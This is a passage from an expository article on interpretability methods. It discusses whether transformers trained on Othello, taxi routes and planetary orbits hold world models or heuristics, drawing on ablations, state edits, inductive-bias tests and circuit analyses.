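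Such a departure shows that the two tasks don't depend on one shared quantity alone, but a world model normally contains many quantities. A model of a 64-square board could produce a reversed association if some neurons carried more information about some squares than about others. If a researcher treated two cells of the Sudoku grid as the two tasks, the points would probably lie on a falling curve, because removing one cell's neurons lowered its logit and slightly raised the other's. A falling curve isn't a reversed association, but it does rule out a single quantity that helps both tasks, even though the network has a world model. Points on a single curve don't rule out heuristics either. If every kind of damage removed equal shares of the two tasks' rules, that share would act as the single quantity.

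Averaging over runs can make two tasks appear to depend on different quantities even when both depend on only one. Suppose a state of strength *s* gives a performance of *s*² on task A and √*s* on task B. One way of removing components always leaves *s* at 0.5, while another leaves it at 1 in half the runs and at 0 in the rest. The first method averages 0.25 on task A and about 0.71 on task B, while the second averages 0.5 on both.

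| Condition | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *s* always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| *s* either 1 or 0, equally often | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Task A improves and task B gets worse from one damaged condition to the other, and the intact network does better on both tasks than either damaged network. This is a reversed association, even though *s* determines the result of every run. The same pattern could appear when a researcher averages over inputs that depend on *s* to different degrees. Plotting each run and each input separately avoids this artefact, but requires a graded measure such as the logit margin.

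## Editing the internal state and testing unfamiliar situations

The measurements so far show how much worse a network performs when a researcher removes or replaces parts of it. In a state edit, the researcher changes the network's internal description to that of a different situation and checks whether the outputs change to match. The two hypotheses predict different results for this test, even where they predict the same ablation curve.

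### Changing a disc and deleting it

Suppose the player to move in an Othello game has a disc on E4, the opponent has discs on D4 and D5, and the surrounding squares are empty. C4 is a legal move because it traps D4 between C4 and E4. D6 is illegal because the line from D6 runs through D5 and D4 and ends at an empty square. If D4 belonged to the player instead, C4 would trap nothing and become illegal, while D6 would trap D5 against D4 and become legal.

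If a network stores the colour of D4 once and works out every legal move from it, editing that colour should make the network both drop C4 and add D6. A network with separate rules for C4 and D6, each of which works out the colours it needs from the moves played so far, should respond only where the edit happens to affect a rule. It might drop C4 without adding D6, and the resulting list of legal moves would be wrong for both the original board and the edited one.

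Deleting the colour of D4 is less informative than editing it. After a deletion, C4 should become less likely under either hypothesis, and neither network should predict any particular set of moves instead. A successful edit has to make the network predict one specific set of moves, including moves that are illegal in the game actually played.

The same contrast applies to single neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked neurons in multilingual models by how much information they carry about a grammatical property, such as whether a word is singular or plural. They then changed the top-ranked neurons in one of two ways. Deletion sets a neuron to zero, which can overshoot, as it did with the true-or-false statements in the section on dropout. Translation shifts the neuron by the difference between its average activations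 for the two values of the property. If a neuron averages 1.2 on singular words and 0.4 on plural ones, shifting it from singular towards plural subtracts 0.8.

Antverg and Belinkov wanted an intervention to change only that property of the model's prediction, so "dog" should become "dogs" and not "table". They found that the neurons from which a classifier most easily reads the property overlap with the ones the model relies on but are not the same. Their simplest ranking, by the difference between the two averages, did not stand out when classifiers had to read the property from the chosen neurons, but the model relied more on the neurons it picked than on those picked by the other two rankings. A researcher who can read a property from a network's activations therefore still has to show that the network uses it.

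### The Othello edit, step by step

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the original Othello-GPT and made the first edits of its board. They began with a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts the contents of a square from the network's activations. At the best layer it got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when they trained the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The edit then went as follows:

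1. Run the network on the first part of a game and read its internal board, *B*, with the probe.
2. Choose one square and a new content for it, which gives a target board, *B′*.
3. Take the activations for the latest move after layer 4 and adjust them in small steps, in the direction that makes the probe report *B′*.
4. Let the next layer compute its output, adjust the activations again, and repeat until the last layer.
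5. Count the legal moves on *B′*, take that many of the network's highest-scoring moves, and compare the two sets.

The repetition in step 4 matters because later layers can undo a single edit. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, they changed a disc after one layer and the next layer changed it back. Attention heads can bring in information from earlier moves, which the edit doesn't touch. After several more edits, the later layers no longer reversed the change. This resembles the self-repair that follows an ablation. A researcher who edited only one layer might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use its internal board.

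Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler edit. Li and colleagues had trained probes to classify discs as black or white, and linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong. Nanda and colleagues instead trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these probes correctly identified the contents of up to 99.6% of squares. Each class then corresponds to a direction in activation space, and simply adding the "mine" direction for a square at every layer flips the disc there.

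Both groups counted errors per board, meaning illegal moves in the network's top set plus legal moves missing from it. The column without an edit shows the errors in the network's ordinary predictions, measured against the legal moves on the target board.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
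| Nanda and colleagues, flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues, edits in the second half of a game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

The average errors in Li and colleagues' rows are low enough to exclude a patchwork of heuristics on most boards. The network's set of moves is the same size as the set of legal moves, so each illegal move it includes leaves out a legal one, and a board with any mistake has at least two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94% of the 1,000 reachable boards had no mistakes. On the unreachable boards, the figure is at least 97%. No game in the training data could have led to those boards, so the network can't have memorised which moves are legal there.

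Nanda and colleagues' edit adds a fixed vector, so for it to produce the right moves on many different boards, later layers have to combine the new colour with the other squares. A fixed vector added just before the output would raise and lower the scores of the same moves in every game. In the example above, flipping D4 made D6 legal only because an opponent's disc lay on D5 and D6 was empty.

### What a successful edit leaves open

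The edits don't show how the network computes the board state. The rule neurons described earlier, which push particular squares towards "mine" or "opponent's", could produce that entire state, and the edits would still succeed.

These edits also don't show that the network keeps only one record of each disc. A probe finds whatever in the activations correlates with the disc's colour. If ten rules each had a separate copy of the colour, the probe's direction would probably include all ten, and adding it would change them together. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest this is because later layers still read what earlier ones wrote, or because the network repairs itself. Editing one suspected copy at a time would be a harder test, though the other copies might reverse the edit.

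The network also may not depend on the board in every position. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes gave all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's running total ranked the legal moves on top. From about the 30th move, the legal moves often came first. Few squares are empty late in the game and most of them are legal, so simple cues may be enough. Yet edits in the second half of the game still worked, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. Nanda and colleagues guess that the network has several circuits for the same task, or that it makes a quick estimate and corrects it with the board in later layers. If either is right, a heuristic ensemble and a world model operate side by side in the same positions, and ablating one would leave the other to support the answer.

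Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested a different claim in their replication, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello games. After training on all of the nearly 24 million synthetic games, each model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, far more than two separate 0.1% error rates would give.

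Yuan and Søgaard compared models without editing their states. They looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's and found similarities between 69% and 97%, where 100% means that the activations point the same way after mapping. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. That is doubtful because the activations came from the last layer, just before the output, where models that predict similar moves would tend to have similar activations whatever computation led to them. The compared models had also seen only 20,000 games. At that stage, the versions trained on synthetic games predicted an illegal move 24% to 38% of the time, so their similarity can't show that they shared an accurate representation of the board.

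### Two routes to the same corner

Good predictions of single moves are weak evidence of an internal state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an extreme case in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. In their variant of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that always gives the seven columns equal probability predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, despite having no information about the board. Legal moves are harder to guess in Othello, where an untrained Othello-GPT predicts an illegal move 93% of the time. But the general problem remains, because two situations can allow the same next move and differ only several moves later.

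Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences, in worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They use two measures:

- Compression applies to two sequences that lead to the same state. Whatever can follow one of them can follow the other, so the model should accept the same continuations after both.
- Distinction applies to two sequences that lead to different states. Some continuations are possible after only one of them, and the model should accept those after that sequence and reject them after the other.

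A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every step more than a small threshold probability.

Vafa and colleagues tried the measures on taxi rides through Manhattan. They represented the street network as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers on rides written as a destination and a list of turns ("north, east, east"). The models almost always predicted a turn that the streets allow, and they usually found the shortest route, but their compression and distinction scores were poor. The street map implied by the models' outputs contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets.

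Vafa and colleagues also forced the taxi off its chosen route. A driver with a map can plan a new route after a wrong turn, which someone who has only memorised good routes cannot do. The models' performance broke down on these detours, and the researchers concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the map. They found similar gaps in models trained on Othello and on logic puzzles.

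Unlike an ablation, this test leaves the network intact and changes the situation, so it avoids the question of replacement values. But like an ablation curve, it measures only outputs. A network without a map would fail it, and so might a network with a good map that loses track of where the taxi is. A model may also fail because the test routes are much longer than those in training and it can't plan that far. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) raises this problem and changed the test pairs because of it.

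### The map inside the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the activations of the taxi model that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from when the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections. Using the resulting directions, they could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

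Beckmann and colleagues then edited the model's internal representation of the taxi's position. They placed the taxi at an intersection X, one turn from its destination, and chose another intersection T that was also one turn away but needed a different turn. They subtracted the direction for X from the activations and added the direction for T. The model then chose the turn that leads from T to the destination in 93% of 200 scenes, compared with 8% with the directions of random intersections and 0% without the edit. They chose the strength of the edit on the same 200 scenes, so 93% may be slightly optimistic. Across all 24,877 suitable scenes, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections.

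Editing the model's position should affect more than the next turn. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for an intersection, gave the model a turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 77% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93%. The model therefore mostly carries the edited position forward along the streets, as we would expect if it used a shared map.

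The model also represents the direction of the destination. Deleting this "compass" left the turns legal but made distant destinations very hard to reach. That result alone fits many explanations, since almost any damage to the model makes long routes harder to complete. Setting the compass to north or south gave much more specific evidence, because the taxi then drove in that direction over the next 12 turns.

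Beckmann and colleagues argue that a model with a good map fails so many tests because of superposition. The directions for about 4,500 intersections share a small part of the activation space, and each is on average only 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour, so they interfere with each other. In unusual situations, the signal for the true position weakens and the interference grows until the model acts as if the taxi were at the wrong intersection. The signal weakened sharply when the taxi had already made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such states made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of Vafa and colleagues' map-drawing test.

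Intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar directions. This limits the damage, because a turn that is legal at the wrong corner is then often legal at the right one. The remaining errors appear only at some corners and on some rides, so someone who saw only the outputs could think that separate rules had produced them.

The compression measure was affected too. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the activations at the end of both routes showed the same, correct corner, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. When they moved the destination further away without changing the two routes, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The measure seems to depend heavily on how difficult the rest of the ride is.

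To check this explanation, they added the direction of the true intersection after every turn. If lost position were the only cause of the failures, this should have removed most of them.

| Test | Original model | With the true position reinforced | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detour rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
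| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The explanation accounts for most illegal turns in ordinary test rides but, at least with this correction, only about a quarter of the detour failures. The others may come from poor planning, interference that the correction doesn't remove, or real gaps in the map.

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion is also better supported for the models they trained on other kinds of ride. Beckmann and colleagues made the same measurements on several models, with the following results.

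| Training rides | Intersections read reliably | Intersections where the edit usually works | Detour rides that succeed | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 0.10 |
| Shortest paths with random variation | 17.1% | 16.9% | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 63.1% | 0.52 |
| Random walks, narrower model | 99.7% | 88.5% | 77.5% | 0.52 |

The models in the second and third rows have the same design but were trained on different rides. For the models trained on shortest paths, the readings from inside the network agree with the failed detours, which suggests that these models have no usable map of the individual corners. They had still learned a working compass. So a network can have one part of a world model and lack another, and which parts it has can differ between two networks with the same design.

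Other researchers now use the taxi rides to compare training methods. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), for example, reports results on the shortest-path rides using measures mostly taken from Vafa and colleagues. If Beckmann and colleagues are right, a higher score on these measures could mean that a model has a better map, or only that it tracks its position better on the same map.

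### What a network learns easily from a few examples

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tests how a network adapts. It starts from the idea that a few examples never determine a rule, so a learner has to fill the gaps with its own assumptions, which are called its inductive bias. If a network has a model of the board, it should fill the gaps in terms of boards.

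In the simplest version of the test, the researcher gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, and trains the network further on a small set of labelled inputs. For Othello, an input is a list of moves and the state is the board it leads to. The researcher then records the network's predictions on new inputs and repeats the procedure with many random labellings. Two move lists that lead to the same board should get the same prediction each time, while two that lead to different boards should often get different predictions. Both checks are necessary because a network that always predicts 0 would pass the first.

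Vafa and colleagues found only weak biases towards the true state in Othello and in a simpler task where the state is a position on a lattice. Instead, the networks tended to treat different states alike if they allowed the same legal next moves.

Their main example is planetary motion. They simulated solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it hadn't seen. But when they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions were poor. They searched for a formula to describe the predicted forces, and the formulas they found didn't resemble Newton's law and changed with the sample of data. They conclude that the network behaves as if it had developed separate heuristics for separate tasks.

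This is more direct evidence of heuristics than any ablation curve, because the failures concern how the network generalises. But the test compares the network with only one world model, which the researcher has to specify. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by forces. A network that represented each orbit as an ellipse would have a compact model of the situation but could still fail a test about forces. The changing formulas are some evidence against this reading, though they describe what the network learned in the second round of training, which may differ from how it predicts orbits.

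Grouping by legal moves may also be compatible with a faithful internal state. In the taxi model, intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions. The closest direction to a given intersection's is 48 degrees away, and the cosine of 48 degrees is 0.67. A weighted sum of the activations trained to respond at one intersection would therefore respond about two thirds as strongly at its nearest neighbour in direction. A new label learned from few examples would spread to other intersections that allow the same turns, even though the network can tell them apart. Beckmann and colleagues likewise argue that a bias towards legal moves can exist alongside a real map.

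The Othello edits and the newer inductive-bias results are therefore compatible. The edits show that the network uses its internal board to predict legal moves, the task it learned. The inductive-bias results suggest that further training on an unrelated task mostly doesn't draw on that board. Othello-GPT has a world model if the definition only requires that the network use the board in its original task, but it may not if the board must also carry over to new tasks.

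### How flexible the reading of the network may be

Every state edit needs an alignment map, which translates between activations and the state. In Othello-GPT, the map assigns a direction in activation space to "D4 is mine". A general version of the method, called causal abstraction, tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher maps the algorithm's intermediate values to parts of the activations, changes one of those parts, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm requires.

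The result depends on how complicated the map may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. As a simplified case, suppose that a network and an algorithm give the same outputs, and that the activations at some layer still determine the whole input. A complicated enough map can recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm on it, and report the algorithm's intermediate values. To change one of these values, the map can substitute the activations of another input that leads to the required output, so every check succeeds even though the algorithm runs inside the map.

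Limiting the map to weighted sums avoids this, but it also assumes something about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's simplicity against its accuracy. In the Othello work, for example, the linear standard leads to the conclusion that the network doesn't represent the board if squares are labeled black or white, but that it does if they are labeled as the player's or the opponent's.

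This objection is fairly weak against Nanda and colleagues' edit. Their map is a weighted sum fitted to the contents of the squares, not to the network's predictions after an edit. They tuned only the strength of the edit and the choice of layers to make the new moves come out right, so the correct moves are independent evidence that the network uses the board. The objection is stronger when researchers train a flexible map until the edits succeed and then cite that success as evidence.

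### Several explanations, or several views of one mechanism

Even with simple maps, the tests may not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple Boolean functions, which turn inputs of 0 and 1 into an output of 0 or 1, and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They looked at circuits, which are subsets of a network that reproduce its behaviour, and at algorithms that match it under edits. In every kind of case they found several explanations that met the usual criteria:

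- More than one circuit reproduced the same behaviour.
- The same circuit allowed more than one interpretation.
- More than one algorithm passed the causal test.
- A single algorithm matched several different subspaces of the activations.

For example, take a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It could compute "at least one" and "not both" and combine them, or compute "only the first" and "only the second" and add them. Both methods give the same outputs, and Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that a researcher could find acceptable evidence for both. An edit that confirms one description of a network therefore doesn't rule out another, unless the researcher tests a case where the two predict different results. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria.

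How much this matters for larger networks depends on what the competing explanations share. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits were for a copying task, in which the model should continue "A B C D … A B C" with D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data, and added a mixed sample as a control. They then searched for a circuit three times for each of the five samples in each model, for 75 circuits in total.

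Bayat Makou and colleagues found that each band's circuit worked about as well on the other bands, although the circuits contained different connections and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They also swapped internal activations between bands and found them interchangeable. Even within one band, repeated searches returned different circuits that did the same job.

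They attribute the differences to the search method, which removes connections one at a time and discards those whose removal does little harm. If several connections can do the same work, tiny differences between inputs decide which survive. The same effect could mislead a researcher who ranks components by how much damage ablating them does on different inputs. The top-ranked components would differ between inputs, as one would expect of a set of heuristics, even though one mechanism handled them all.

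Bayat Makou and colleagues built a control to check that their method could detect real specialisation. They trained small transformers on a task where one cue meant copying from the prompt and another meant answering from memorised pairs. In six of the trained models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The circuit search and the transfer tests also showed two different mechanisms in those models.

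This makes the non-uniqueness of circuits less worrying than it looked in the small networks, because many different circuits can be samples of one mechanism. The other ambiguities that Méloux and colleagues found remain, such as two algorithms that fit the same network. The evidence comes mainly from copying, with a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, and it covers connections between whole components. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test whether the model treats rare and common tokens differently at particular positions in the text or through separate features within one component.
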